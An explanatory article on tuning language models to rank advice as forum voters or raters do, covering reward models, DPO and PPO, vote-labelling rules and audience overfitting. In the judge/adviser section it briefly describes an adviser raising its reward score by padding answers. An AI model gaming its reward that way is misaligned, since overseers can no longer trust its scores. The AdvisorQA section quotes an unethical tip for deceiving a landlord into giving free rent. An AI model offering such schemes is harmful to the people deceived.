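# Tuning language models to judge advice as people do, and the risk of fitting a narrow audience

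## What does it mean to tune a model to judge advice as people do?

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it write answers to questions. Developers can train it further to rank advice roughly as a particular group of people does. The group is usually members of an online forum who voted on each other's comments, but sometimes it is paid raters or professionals in the field. The tuned model can then pick the best of several drafts, grade another system's answers, or supply the target for training a second model to write advice. How useful this is depends on whether the group's ranking was worth copying and whether the people who later receive the advice would have ranked it similarly.

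In an invented case, a woman lent her younger brother $3,000 eighteen months ago. He has repaid none of it and has just posted photos from a beach holiday, and the family will meet at a wedding in three weeks. She asks strangers what to do. One tells her to write to him this week and propose repayments of $150 a month. Another tells her to treat the money as gone, keep quiet and never lend to him again. A third tells her to ring him and ask how he is before she mentions the loan, since a friend may have paid for the holiday and he may be in more trouble than he lets on.

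A debt counsellor would probably rank the repayment plan first. Somebody who has watched a family fall out over a loan might prefer to write the money off, and somebody who has hidden their own money trouble would want the phone call. All three understand the question, but they weigh the $3,000 against the relationship with the brother differently. The woman has also left out facts that could change any of their answers, such as whether she needs the money.

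A developer who trains a model on arithmetic can have a program check each result. Advice rarely has one correct answer to check against, "just a loose goal we want to achieve", as *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) puts it. But people can fairly easily look at two answers and say which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026) says a core reason the approach succeeds is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert also warns that the answer raters chose is only better than the alternatives they saw, and that all of them may be wrong, which matters a lot for advice.

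Parts of an answer can be true or false. One question in Zellers and colleagues' test came from a manager in New Jersey whose employer had banned eating in the building, and the top-voted reply depended on a point of state law about meal breaks. Voters who don't know the law can still vote on that reply, and their votes count as much as a lawyer's.

### The judge and the adviser

This work can produce two different models, a judge and an adviser, which are easy to confuse. The judge reads a question with an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that people would rank higher. The adviser writes the answers. Both normally start as ordinary language models. To make a judge, developers usually replace the last layer, which picks the next word, with one that outputs a single score. They call the judge a reward model when they use its scores to help train an adviser. They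 can also use the scores without any further training. For example, the adviser can draft sixteen answers, and the system then shows the one with the highest score.

Success at ranking comments is weak evidence that a judge will make a good training target, because an adviser in training soon produces answers unlike any comment in the judge's data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls this mismatch the reward-model generalization gap. In its example, raters often prefer a detailed answer because the terse one omits an important qualification, and a judge may learn from this that length predicts preference. An adviser can then raise its score by padding its answers.

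The rankings come from community votes, paid raters or domain experts. Votes are cheap, and millions already exist. Reddit is divided into topic forums called subreddits, where any reader can vote a comment up or down, and the site shows the upvotes minus the downvotes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose votes for *AdvisorQA* so that a handful of annotators would not determine the ranking. However, a developer who uses votes knows almost nothing about the voters.

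A developer who uses paid raters at least gets to choose them and word the question, but can afford only a few per answer. Zellers and colleagues had three workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, compare each pair of answers, and took the majority's choice. This cost $1.86 per machine answer. Domain experts ought to know more, but the word "expert" can be used loosely. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it for people who told a recruitment site that they worked as teachers, coaches, counsellors, human-resources staff and the like. They concede that these raters "may not technically be" experts.

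### From comparisons to scores

Whatever the source, most developers turn the rankings into preference pairs: two answers to one question, with a label on the one that people preferred. The judge then has to produce scores that fit the labels. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

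The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Suppose the judge gives the repayment plan 1.2 and the write-off 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the judge predicts that the repayment plan wins 69 percent of the time. If people preferred the repayment plan, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If they preferred the write-off, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and the training step narrows the gap between the two scores.

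Predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the woman's question changes no prediction. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two sets of scores as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each question. A developer therefore cannot tell from comparisons between answers to the same question whether a 1.2 on the woman's question is as good as a 1.2 on somebody else's.

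The 69 percent is also ambiguous. It could describe an audience in which everybody leans slightly toward the repayment plan and wavers from day to day, or one in which 69 percent of people firmly want the plan and the other 31 percent firmly want the debt forgiven. The formula gives both audiences the same gap in scores, and a system that always shows the higher-scoring answer will always give nearly a third of the divided audience the answer they do not want. Longer rankings do not remove this problem, because the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to a whole ranked list, still gives each answer one score.

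### Training the adviser

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method and needs no judge. The developer collects good answers, such as the top-voted comments in a set of threads, and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. The model never sees a bad answer marked as bad. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out that the developer must either keep only the very best answers and have little data, or include more and train the model to imitate mediocre ones. On tasks where answers ranged from better to worse, they found that models trained to rank answers were much better at picking the better one than models trained to imitate. Where answers were simply right or wrong, the two methods performed about equally well. None of the tasks involved advice, but advice also ranges from better to worse.

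PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, brings in the judge. The adviser, usually after some supervised fine-tuning, writes an answer; the judge scores it; and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Left alone, this would drive the adviser toward whatever the judge happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The adviser maximises, on average,

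judge's score − β × log(adviser's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that the adviser has become 20 times as likely to write costs 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, and so it has to earn at least that much extra from the judge. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the adviser close to the kind of answer on which the judge is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the adviser can collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

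DPO, or direct preference optimization, pursues the same goal without a separate judge. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The ideal adviser takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this says that an answer's score equals β times the log of how much more likely the adviser makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the question. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute straight from preference pairs:

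loss = −log sigmoid(β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))

Each log-ratio compares the adviser's probability for an answer with the starting model's. Training raises the preferred answer's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's, with the strongest adjustments where the adviser has the order wrong. Because the formula includes the starting model, the penalty is still there implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Rafailov and colleagues reported results at least as good as PPO's with a much simpler method. However, their models had at most 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the tasks were film-review sentiment, summaries and short dialogues.

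Lambert describes preference tuning of either kind as one of several training stages in current practice, and as largely about style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. This calls for some caution with advice, because tuning may well change the style of a reply more than the action it recommends.

### Early work on forum advice

Zellers and colleagues trained language models to give advice. They collected 616,000 pieces of advice on 188,000 situations from subreddits such as Relationships, Marriage, TechSupport and LegalAdvice, and used about 600,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning. They tested the models on 200 situations posted to Reddit in late October and early November 2020, after the training data ended. Workers compared the top-scoring Reddit reply with a model's reply, without knowing which was which. The best model, T5 with 11 billion parameters, beat the Reddit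 reply 14.5 percent of the time. GPT-3, which was much larger but which the team could not fine-tune, did so 4 percent of the time, level with a simple program that found the most similar old question and returned its top answer.

As a check, the team also entered the second-highest-scoring human reply, which won 41 percent of the time. They took this as a sign that the workers often agreed with Reddit's voters. The sign is fairly weak, because the reply would have won 50 percent of the time if the workers' choices were unrelated to the vote ranking.

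Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. Human comparisons are expensive, so before training on them they added a stage of preference pre-training on public data. This data included 5.8 million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism, and 1.1 million from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better. They chose the subreddits by hand, including relationship_advice, personalfinance, gaming and malefashionadvice. The extra stage helped models above roughly a billion parameters when the final task had only 500 comparisons, and helped large models somewhat less when it had 5,000.

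One of their findings bears directly on audiences. Pre-training on the ranked pairs carried over to new tasks less well than pre-training on cruder labels that marked each text as good or bad. The crude labels did about 5 percent better at 500 comparisons and 2 percent better at 5,000. They suspect that a judge that has learned one ranking must unlearn it before it can learn another. They tested this on a toy problem by pre-training models on increasingly scrambled versions of a fixed order of symbols. Past a certain amount of scrambling, the pre-trained model learned the true order more slowly than a model with no pre-training.

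Newer work has gone further than both papers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained judges of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They tested them on a wide range of outside benchmarks, whereas Askell and colleagues had tested only on data like their final training sets. With more data, the judges got steadily better at catching answers with planted flaws, and the larger ones also got better at recognising correct answers. Wang and colleagues found no such trend for subjective preferences. They attribute this partly to style, because some of the tests favoured long, rich answers, while the judges became more neutral about them as training went on. Most advice is subjective, so training on another ten million votes may not improve an advice judge much.

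The 14.5 percent is even more out of date. Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a subreddit about self-discipline, and had 161 raters compare highly voted comments with replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, without telling them which was which. Both models ranked clearly above the top-voted comments, and the gap grew when raters considered benefit over several months. The team had given neither model special training for the forum. The study covers only one subreddit, on a mild subject, and the models' replies were longer. In a subset of 25 posts, GPT-4o averaged 191 words against 113 for the top comment. The models may also have seen some of the threads in training, although GPT-4o also ranked ahead on 20 newer posts rated by three of the researchers. Still, a developer no longer needs forum votes to get a model to write advice that people like. Votes can help to choose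 among fluent answers, which makes it more important to know whose choices a judge has learned.

### What "overfitting" means here

Overfitting normally means that a model has learned its training data too closely and does worse on other data. A model that judges advice can overfit to the threads, subjects or people in its training data, and each problem has a different remedy.

A judge that overfits to its training examples has in effect memorised particular threads, so it does noticeably worse on unseen threads from the same forum, even when the subjects are the same. Developers can detect this by testing the judge on threads held back from training. They also commonly train on each preference pair only once, a practice Lambert attributes to the risk of overfitting.

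Testing a judge on held-back threads can miss overfitting to the topic. Suppose a judge is trained only on relationship threads, where the popular reply tends to be the one that tells the poster to leave. That pattern still works on held-back relationship threads. But on a question about a lease, the same voters might favour the reply that cites the notice period, and the judge has no basis for ranking it first. Training on threads about more subjects would probably help.

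Audience overfitting is harder to see. Here the judge matches the people who supplied the rankings in ways that make it worse for other people it serves. Go back to the woman and her brother, and suppose that the forum's voters mostly live far from their relatives and favour a firm repayment plan. A judge tuned on their votes puts the plan on top and does well on every held-back thread, because the same sort of people voted there too. If the tool's users come from families in which siblings share money as a matter of course, the ranking is wrong for them, and no amount of extra data from the forum will reveal it. (For a tool that serves only the forum's own members, the same close fit would be no fault at all.)

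*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports on strong models that learned preferences from weak labels, looked successful on data like their training data, and then failed to transfer to other preference datasets. Such datasets often differ in both subject matter and raters, so a developer can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether the topic or the audience caused it. Separating the two would require different groups of people to rank the same answers to the same questions.

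## How do votes on comments become training labels?

A forum records each comment's text, posting time and vote score. To train a judge, a developer has to turn these records into preference pairs, or into labels that mark single answers as good or poor. A comment's score depends both on how many people saw it and on what they thought of it, so a higher score alone does not show that one comment is better than another.

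Suppose the woman whose brother owes her $3,000 posts her question on Reddit. Comment A, the repayment plan, arrives in hour 1 and finishes with a score of 40. Comment B, the phone call, arrives in hour 3 and finishes with 60. Comment C, which tells her to write the money off, arrives in hour 5 and finishes with 12. B probably did well on its merits, since it overtook a comment with a two-hour start. C's score is harder to interpret, because voters may have disliked the comment or most of them may have left before it appeared.

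### Why early comments score higher

A comment posted in a thread's first hour competes with few others at first, and everyone who opens the thread later can see it. Its early votes move it up the page, where more people read it and vote on it. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, point out that Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, although popular posts often attract thousands. Most comments in their sample never received any votes.

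They also describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, who had people rate social media posts under several orderings. Random order gave the least biased ratings. When the most popular posts came first, small early differences in votes led to inconsistent final scores.

The head start that early comments get could cause a systematic error in an advice judge. People who answer within minutes probably write differently from people who think about the question for longer, so a judge trained on raw scores may learn to prefer the way fast repliers write.

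### The timestamp rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), by Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), contains 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. Both comments in a pair reply directly to the same post. The team kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its higher score.

The team describes this rule in two conflicting ways in the dataset's README file. In the summary, a comment counts as preferred if it came after the other and still scored higher. In the list of selection criteria, the preferred comment must have come "no later than" the other, which reverses the order. One data field gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the less preferred one, and the team notes that this number is never negative, so the preferred comment must have come later or in the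 same second.

In the woman's thread, the timestamp rule keeps only the pair that ranks B over A. A and B both outscored C, but they also had more time to collect votes, so the rule drops both pairs that include C. A developer who followed the selection criterion as worded would wrongly keep A over C and B over C, and discard B over A.

The rule avoids having to estimate how many votes an extra hour is worth, but it discards a good deal of data, and does so unevenly. The first comment in a thread can never win a pair (unless another appeared in the same second), and the last can never lose one. If a debt counsellor gave the woman excellent advice within ten minutes and everybody upvoted it, that advice could appear in the dataset only as the loser to a later, even more popular comment. Phrases that suggest a comment came late, such as "adding to what others have said", might also become clues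 to the label, even though the judge never sees the timestamps.

An earlier comment doesn't always get more readers, either. Only a handful of people might have seen A in its first two hours, while B arrived just as the post became popular. The timestamp rule makes exposure a less likely explanation for B's win but doesn't rule it out.

For SHP, the Stanford team chose well-known subreddits where people valued answers for their helpfulness and where the answers had some objective basis, rather than resting entirely on personal experience. Two cooking subreddits supply about a quarter of the pairs, while legal advice, medical questions and human resources together supply about a tenth. None of the subreddits is for families or relationships, so the woman's question would not be in the dataset. The team also required a score of at least 10 for each post and at least 2 for each comment. Reddit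 comments start with a score of 1, so each comment had at least one upvote.

When the team collected the data, Reddit's terms allowed copying and display of users' content. By July 2023, the terms gave no right to train a machine-learning model on that content without the rightsholders' express permission. Stack Exchange content is under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution and requires any shared adaptations to carry the same terms.

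### The net-vote rule

A developer can instead keep every pair of answers with different vote scores and label the higher one as preferred, much as Askell and colleagues did with their Reddit comments. Applied to the woman's thread, the net-vote rule keeps all three pairs:

| Pair | Timestamp rule | Net-vote rule | Higher score ÷ lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | keeps | keeps | 1.5 |
| A over C | drops | keeps | 3.3 |
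| B over C | drops | keeps | 5.0 |

The extra pairs are useful if C really was the worst answer, because they add C to the data as a loser and A, an early comment that readers liked, as a winner. But if C scored 12 only because it came late, two of the three labels are unsupported. More threads would not fix this, because they would also tend to favour early comments.

The timestamp rule would keep about half of all such pairs if arrival time were unrelated to score, but early comments tend to score higher, so it should keep fewer. A forum with millions of threads would probably still have enough pairs left. On a small forum, such as one for tenants in one city, the net-vote rule may be the only way to get enough training pairs.

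Either rule can let busy threads dominate. Fifty comments with different scores give 1,225 pairs under the net-vote rule, as many as about 400 threads with three comments each. Yet those pairs contain only fifty pieces of advice on one problem, and each comment appears in 49 of them. The Stanford team collected at most 50 comments per post for this reason, and suggests that developers further limit the number of pairs from each post. The usual practice of training on each pair only once matters even more here because the same comments appear in many pairs.

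### Fewer pairs with larger gaps

Both rules give the same label whether a comment wins narrowly or by a wide margin. The Stanford team records the ratio of the two scores so that developers can drop pairs with similar scores. It tested this by training FLAN-T5-xl, a language model from Google, to judge pairs from AskCulinary, a cooking subreddit. The team trained it only on pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice the other's score, with no more than five pairs from each post. The resulting judge was more accurate on test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, and the team saw "no real downsides" at higher ratios.

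A smaller set of clearer labels also helped with fairly close calls. But the team changed two things at once, so some of the gain may have come from the limit of five pairs per post rather than from the larger ratio. The result also covers only one cooking forum.

A large ratio can also be weak evidence. A score of 4 against 2 passes the filter, but it represents only three net upvotes against one. If four people chose between the comments by tossing a coin, half the time they would split three to one. A score of 600 against 400 fails the filter, although coin tosses would almost never produce such a gap. A developer could require a minimum number of votes as well as a minimum ratio.

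No pair from the woman's thread would pass both this filter and the timestamp rule. Only B over A passes the timestamp rule, and its ratio is 1.5. The other two pairs have large ratios, but in both the winner was posted earlier. A large gap can come from exposure as easily as from quality, so it makes sense to apply the ratio filter after the timestamp rule, not instead of it.

A developer can also make a judge look better by testing it on pairs in which one comment far outscored the other, because people's strong preferences are easier to predict than their weak ones. The Stanford team recommends reporting accuracy at each score ratio instead of a single figure. A FLAN-T5-xl judge agreed with the label on 72 to 73 percent of all the SHP test pairs that fitted its input limit, and on between 65 and 80 percent of those from individual subreddits.

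### Cut-offs within a subreddit

Some developers label single comments rather than pairs. For *VASTU*, a benchmark of 75,000 Reddit comments, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ranked the comments in each of 15 subreddits by score. They labelled a comment "high" if it was above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and "low" if it was below the 70th. They left out the 25 percent in between, then drew equal numbers of high and low comments. The advice subreddits among the 15 were personalfinance, legaladvice and DIY.

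The labels for the woman's three comments now depend on how other comments in the subreddit score. If the 95th percentile in a small subreddit is a score of 50 and the 70th is 8, B is labeled high, and A and C are discarded because they fall in between. If those percentiles are 200 and 15 in a busier subreddit, C is labeled low, and A and B are discarded.

Each community has its own cut-offs because a score of 60 is exceptional in one community and ordinary in another. Separate cut-offs also let each community's votes define what it values. This is useful because *ComPO* (2024) reports more accurate predictions from judges that also received information about the subreddit. The wide gap between the groups removes most close calls. Comments don't have to be compared with others in the same thread, so even a lone reply can get a label.

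But this rule does not correct for the head start, and it adds a second exposure problem because it compares comments on different posts. A joke under a post that half the subreddit read can easily outscore the best answer to a question that twenty people read. A judge trained on these labels may learn which questions attract many readers. Within-thread pairs avoid this second problem because both comments answer the same question.

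The "low" label is also ambiguous. If most comments receive no votes, as Glenski and Weninger found, many comments below the 70th percentile may have gone unnoticed, yet they get the same label as comments that people read and voted down. SHP's minimum score of 2 reduces this problem by excluding comments without at least one upvote, but it also excludes advice that readers clearly rejected.

### A reply's score relative to its parent's

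*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) labels each reply by comparing its score with that of its parent, the comment directly above it. A reply is "rewarding" if its score is at least 40 percent of the parent's, and "non-rewarding" otherwise. Scott and Roberts chose this rule to adjust for community size, since their data, about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, is far too varied for one fixed cut-off.

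A, B and C answer the woman's post directly. Suppose someone replies to B that the woman should text first because her brother never picks up the phone. B has 60 points, so the reply needs 24 to count as rewarding. It would need 16 under A and only 5 under C. The same reply with 10 points would therefore be rewarding under C but non-rewarding under A or B.

The parent's score roughly indicates how many people were reading that part of the thread, so the parent-relative rule partly controls for exposure, which the subreddit cut-offs do not. It also uses replies deep in a conversation, which SHP leaves out. But the parent always comes first and sits higher on the page. The 40 percent threshold partly allows for this, though the right allowance surely depends on whether the reply was posted two minutes after its parent or the next day.

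The rule has a worse problem with low scores. As Scott and Roberts state it, a reply that nobody voted on counts as rewarding whenever its parent has a score of 1 or 2, because a comment starts with 1 point and 40 percent of 2 is only 0.8. Many comments get no votes, so this could affect a large share of the labels unless a developer adds a minimum score. A reply can also earn the label by being funnier than the advice above it, or by pointing out that the advice is wrong. Scott and Roberts wanted to capture humour and tone, so these labels suit their purpose better than they would suit training a judge of advice.

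### Early votes change later votes

All these rules treat each vote as a record of what a reader thought of the comment, but readers can usually see the current score before they vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether seeing the score affects votes, using a five-month experiment on a news site that works much like Reddit. They gave some comments an artificial upvote, gave others an artificial downvote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

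The next person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it. Final scores for these comments were 25 percent higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers tended to correct them. The researchers call the positive effect herding, in which people upvote a comment partly because others already have.

Herding is different from the head start. According to Glenski and Weninger, the site listed comments by recency, not score, so the extra vote did not move a comment up the page. Taylor (2013), in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says that the experiment's artificial votes drew more people to vote, but that changed opinions were also a significant part of the effect. He concludes that a high rating does not necessarily mean high quality.

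The herding effect varied by topic. According to MIT News, it appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. None of these topics is personal advice, so we can't assume the 25 percent figure applies to a relationship forum.

On Reddit itself, Glenski and Weninger found nearly the opposite pattern for comments. Between September 2013 and January 2014, they randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone about 96,000 new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. Four days later they recorded the scores, excluding their own votes. A downvote cut the average comment score by 37 percent, while an upvote did not significantly raise it. In a parallel experiment on posts, an upvote raised the average score by 11 percent.

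They suspect that Reddit's ranking explains this, since in a large thread one downvote may push a new comment out of view, where nobody can offset the vote. Votes on comments also had less effect when they came half an hour or an hour after the comment appeared. This experiment is the more relevant of the two for labelling Reddit comments, though the site has changed since 2014 and a few very high scores heavily influence the averages.

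If one person's downvote in the first few minutes cut B's score by 37 percent, B would fall from 60 points to about 38, just below A. The timestamp rule would then discard the pair, and the net-vote rule would label A as the winner. The 37 percent figure is an average, so a particular comment may lose more or less, but one early vote can cause an error of roughly this size.

The harm to a judge depends on who the early voters are. If their votes are close to random, individual labels become less reliable, but a large dataset will average out much of the error. If the people who read new comments first share a taste, perhaps for blunt replies, herding and ranking spread that taste to the final scores, and more data will not remove it. The experiments do not show which case is closer to the truth, because they assigned the early votes at random. The Stanford team warns that a judge trained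 on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing the score.

### What voters reward

Even a vote that isn't influenced by other people's votes may reflect a comment's wording more than its advice. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) analysed 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits from May to September 2020 to see which features of a post's language raised its chance of scoring in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. The study compared posts within the same subreddit and adjusted for the poster's record, the account's age and the time of posting.

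An increase of one standard deviation in a common readability measure raised the odds of a high score by about 40 percent, and by about 65 percent for newcomers. Posts framed as broad prompts for discussion did better than narrow requests for help, with odds about 43 percent higher for the same size of change. Posts with a larger share of questions had about 30 percent lower odds. Toxic language lowered the odds by about 5 percent, and tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" by about 3 percent.

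The penalty for tentative words is small, though it would be worrying in an advice judge because good advice often has to begin with "it depends". The study also covers only posts, and its findings may not apply to the comments that answer them. A question in a post is often a request for help, whereas a question in a reply may be the most useful part of it. The researchers call their estimates causal only on the assumption that they have accounted for everything else that affects both wording and votes. The quality of a post is hard to rule out as such a factor, because people with more to contribute may also write more clearly.

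In an experiment reported in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, Lu (2026) showed 180 people a real request for help with a family conflict and one of four replies. All four gave the same core advice. One opened with encouragement, telling the poster that they were a great parent for caring so much. Another included some background about the person giving the advice. A third had both additions and the fourth had neither. In an earlier study of 6,621 Reddit advice comments, Lu had found that these two additions were the most strongly associated with higher scores.

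Participants rated the reply on seven-point scales. Encouragement raised the adviser's perceived warmth from 5.28 to 5.81, and background raised perceived competence from 5.10 to 5.59. With both additions, people saw fewer drawbacks in the advice and were more willing to follow it (5.56 versus 5.00). Neither addition, alone or combined with the other, significantly changed how much people believed the advice could solve the problem. This is a single scenario with about 45 people per version, but it shows that a friendly opening can make the same advice more persuasive without making it seem more effective.

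Lu also asked people to vote and explain why. Of the 180, 147 upvoted the reply, 11 downvoted it and 22 did neither. Among the upvoters, 56 said they agreed with the advice, 47 that it was valuable and 39 that they liked it. Under Reddit's etiquette, people should upvote what contributes to the discussion and not downvote something just because they dislike it. The 82 percent upvote rate is no guide to voting on the site, since Lu showed people the buttons and asked for a response, but the mix of reasons probably carries over. One upvoter called the advice "comforting but not that helpful". On a forum, that vote would have counted the same toward the score as one from someone who thought the advice would work.

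## How is a model trained on ranked advice, step by step?

*AdvisorQA*, by Kim and colleagues, is probably the fullest published example of the process. The team collected ranked advice from Reddit, trained a judge on the rankings, used several methods to train models to give advice, and then asked people whether the advice had improved. The final version came out in 2025, but the models the team trained date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. One of them, Meta's Llama 2, recommended a heated hand warmer to someone who asked how to keep their hands cool. The results are more useful for comparing training methods than for estimating how well today's models can advise people.

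### The threads

Most of the 10,350 questions come from LifeProTips, a subreddit for practical tips on everyday problems. The team kept 1,000 of them for testing. Questions average 75 words, because people describe their circumstances, and 8.9 answers. The answers to a question receive an average of 164.2 votes in total, spread very unevenly. The top answer gets 71.4 on average, the second 32.4, the fifth 12.7 and the last 0.5.

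One person asked how to train themselves to wake up to an alarm. An answer with 68 votes recommended a very loud alarm clock that also shakes the mattress, along with a phone app that goes off during light sleep. A suggestion to drink plenty of water before bed got 10 votes. An answer that told the person to just get up got no votes.

Of the 9,350 training threads, 1,350 come from UnethicalLifeProTips, a sister subreddit that allows only unethical tips. *LifeTox* (2023), an earlier dataset from largely the same team, includes a typical one. When a tenant complained that the landlord kept walking in without notice, someone suggested putting a cheap, fragile antique just inside the door. After the landlord broke it, the tenant could claim it had held a relative's ashes and get a month's free rent.

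Kim and colleagues mixed these threads in on purpose. Advice can help the person who asks and still be unethical, and they wanted to let other researchers look for ways to make an adviser more helpful without making it less safe. They had also found that models learn unsafe advice much more easily than safe advice. Each answer is labeled safe or unsafe, so a developer can train on the ethical threads alone.

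The votes can do little to train a judge to prefer ethical advice. Every comparison is between two answers in the same thread, and moderators on each forum flag or remove tips that don't belong there, so the training data will rarely contain an ethical answer that beat an unethical one. The votes in unethical threads instead show which tricks readers liked best.

### From a ranked list to a loss

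The team based its judge on the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available (Luce's choice axiom). If that holds, each option has a fixed positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. Using e^score as the weight keeps it positive for any score.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a ranking as a series of such choices. A person picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and carries on until only one is left. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the probability of the whole ranking. For three answers with scores s1, s2 and s3, in the order that people ranked them:

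P(ranking) = e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2 + e^s3) × e^s2 / (e^s2 + e^s3)

The third choice adds nothing, since only one answer remains. Each extra answer adds one more fraction. With two answers, the formula is e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2), which equals sigmoid(s1 − s2), so Plackett-Luce becomes Bradley-Terry.

In the thread about the $3,000 loan, the votes put the phone call first, the repayment plan second and the write-off third. Suppose a judge scores them 2, 1 and 0. The weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, totaling 11.11. The probability that the phone call comes first is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.665. The probability that the repayment plan then beats the write-off is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 0.731. The whole ranking has a probability of about 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49, and the loss is −log 0.49, or about 0.72. If the votes had produced the opposite order, its probability would have been 0.024 and the loss about 3.7,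 so training would have changed the scores much more.

A developer can also use only the first fraction, which is 0.665 for the loan thread. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, does this by comparing one good response with several bad ones and ignoring the order among the bad ones.

Luce's axiom is doubtful for advice. Suppose readers split evenly between the phone call and the repayment plan, and then somebody posts the same plan in different words. The axiom keeps the odds between the phone call and the first plan at one to one, so if the two plans have equal scores, each of the three answers gets a third of the readers. But people who wanted the plan would probably divide between its two versions and leave the phone call with half. On Reddit they could also upvote both versions, so the vote ranking doesn't come from a series of choices. Plackett-Luce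 is better understood as a convenient way to reward a judge for getting the order right than as a description of how people vote.

Kim and colleagues shuffled the comparisons and trained on those rather than on whole lists, because they lacked the GPU capacity to process all of a thread's ranked answers in one batch. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that splitting a ranked list into pairs still leads to the right scores as the data grows, although fitting the whole list uses the data more efficiently. The proof assumes that true scores are a linear function of an answer's features, so it offers some reassurance about the shortcut but no guarantee. Kim and colleagues also went through the comparisons three times instead of the usual once.

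### How well the judge ranked new threads

The judge was Pythia, a small model with 1.4 billion parameters. The team trained five versions, each on a different number of answers per thread: the top two, three, four or five, or all of them. It then tested how often each version scored the top-voted answer above the second and above the last. For comparison, it ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which was not trained on the forum's votes, and on InternLM2, a general-purpose reward model with 20 billion parameters.

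| Judge | Best above second-best | Best above last |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, top two answers | 52.5% | 66.4% |
| Pythia, top five answers | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Pythia, all answers | 56.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| InternLM2 | 53.6% | 63.8% |
| Human evaluators | 66.7% | 83.3% |

Training on five answers instead of two raised accuracy on the closer comparison by five percentage points. One likely reason is that five answers form ten pairs, while two form only one. Training on every answer added many more pairs but did slightly worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise lower in the ranking, where a comment's place may depend more on when it arrived than on what readers thought of it.

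This is plausible because a thread with nine answers has 36 pairs, and 26 of them include at least one comment outside the top five. The last three comments in a thread average 2.4, 1.8 and 0.5 votes, so one or two readers could reverse their order. Many must also be tied, which the basic Plackett-Luce model does not allow, though *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) presents an extension that does. When a judge is trained on every answer, most of its training uses labels like these. Still, the top-five version leads the all-answers version by one percentage point, or ten threads in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

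The lead over GPT-4-Turbo is also less certain than it looks. Kim and colleagues write that their judge "significantly outperforms" GPT-4 at telling the best answer from the second-best, but the gap is 3.5 points on 1,000 test threads. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 1,000, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, and the 95 percent interval would run from about −1 to 8, which includes zero.

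Both models were tested on the same threads, though, so a proper test would look only at the threads where they chose differently. The judge must have been right on 35 more of these than GPT-4-Turbo was. If their errors were independent, they would have disagreed on about 500 threads, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 12 percent of the time. The gap is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if they disagreed on fewer than about 320 threads. The team collected 300 disagreements for another analysis, but these may be only some of the total. The top-five version is also the best of five on these same threads, which slightly inflates its score.

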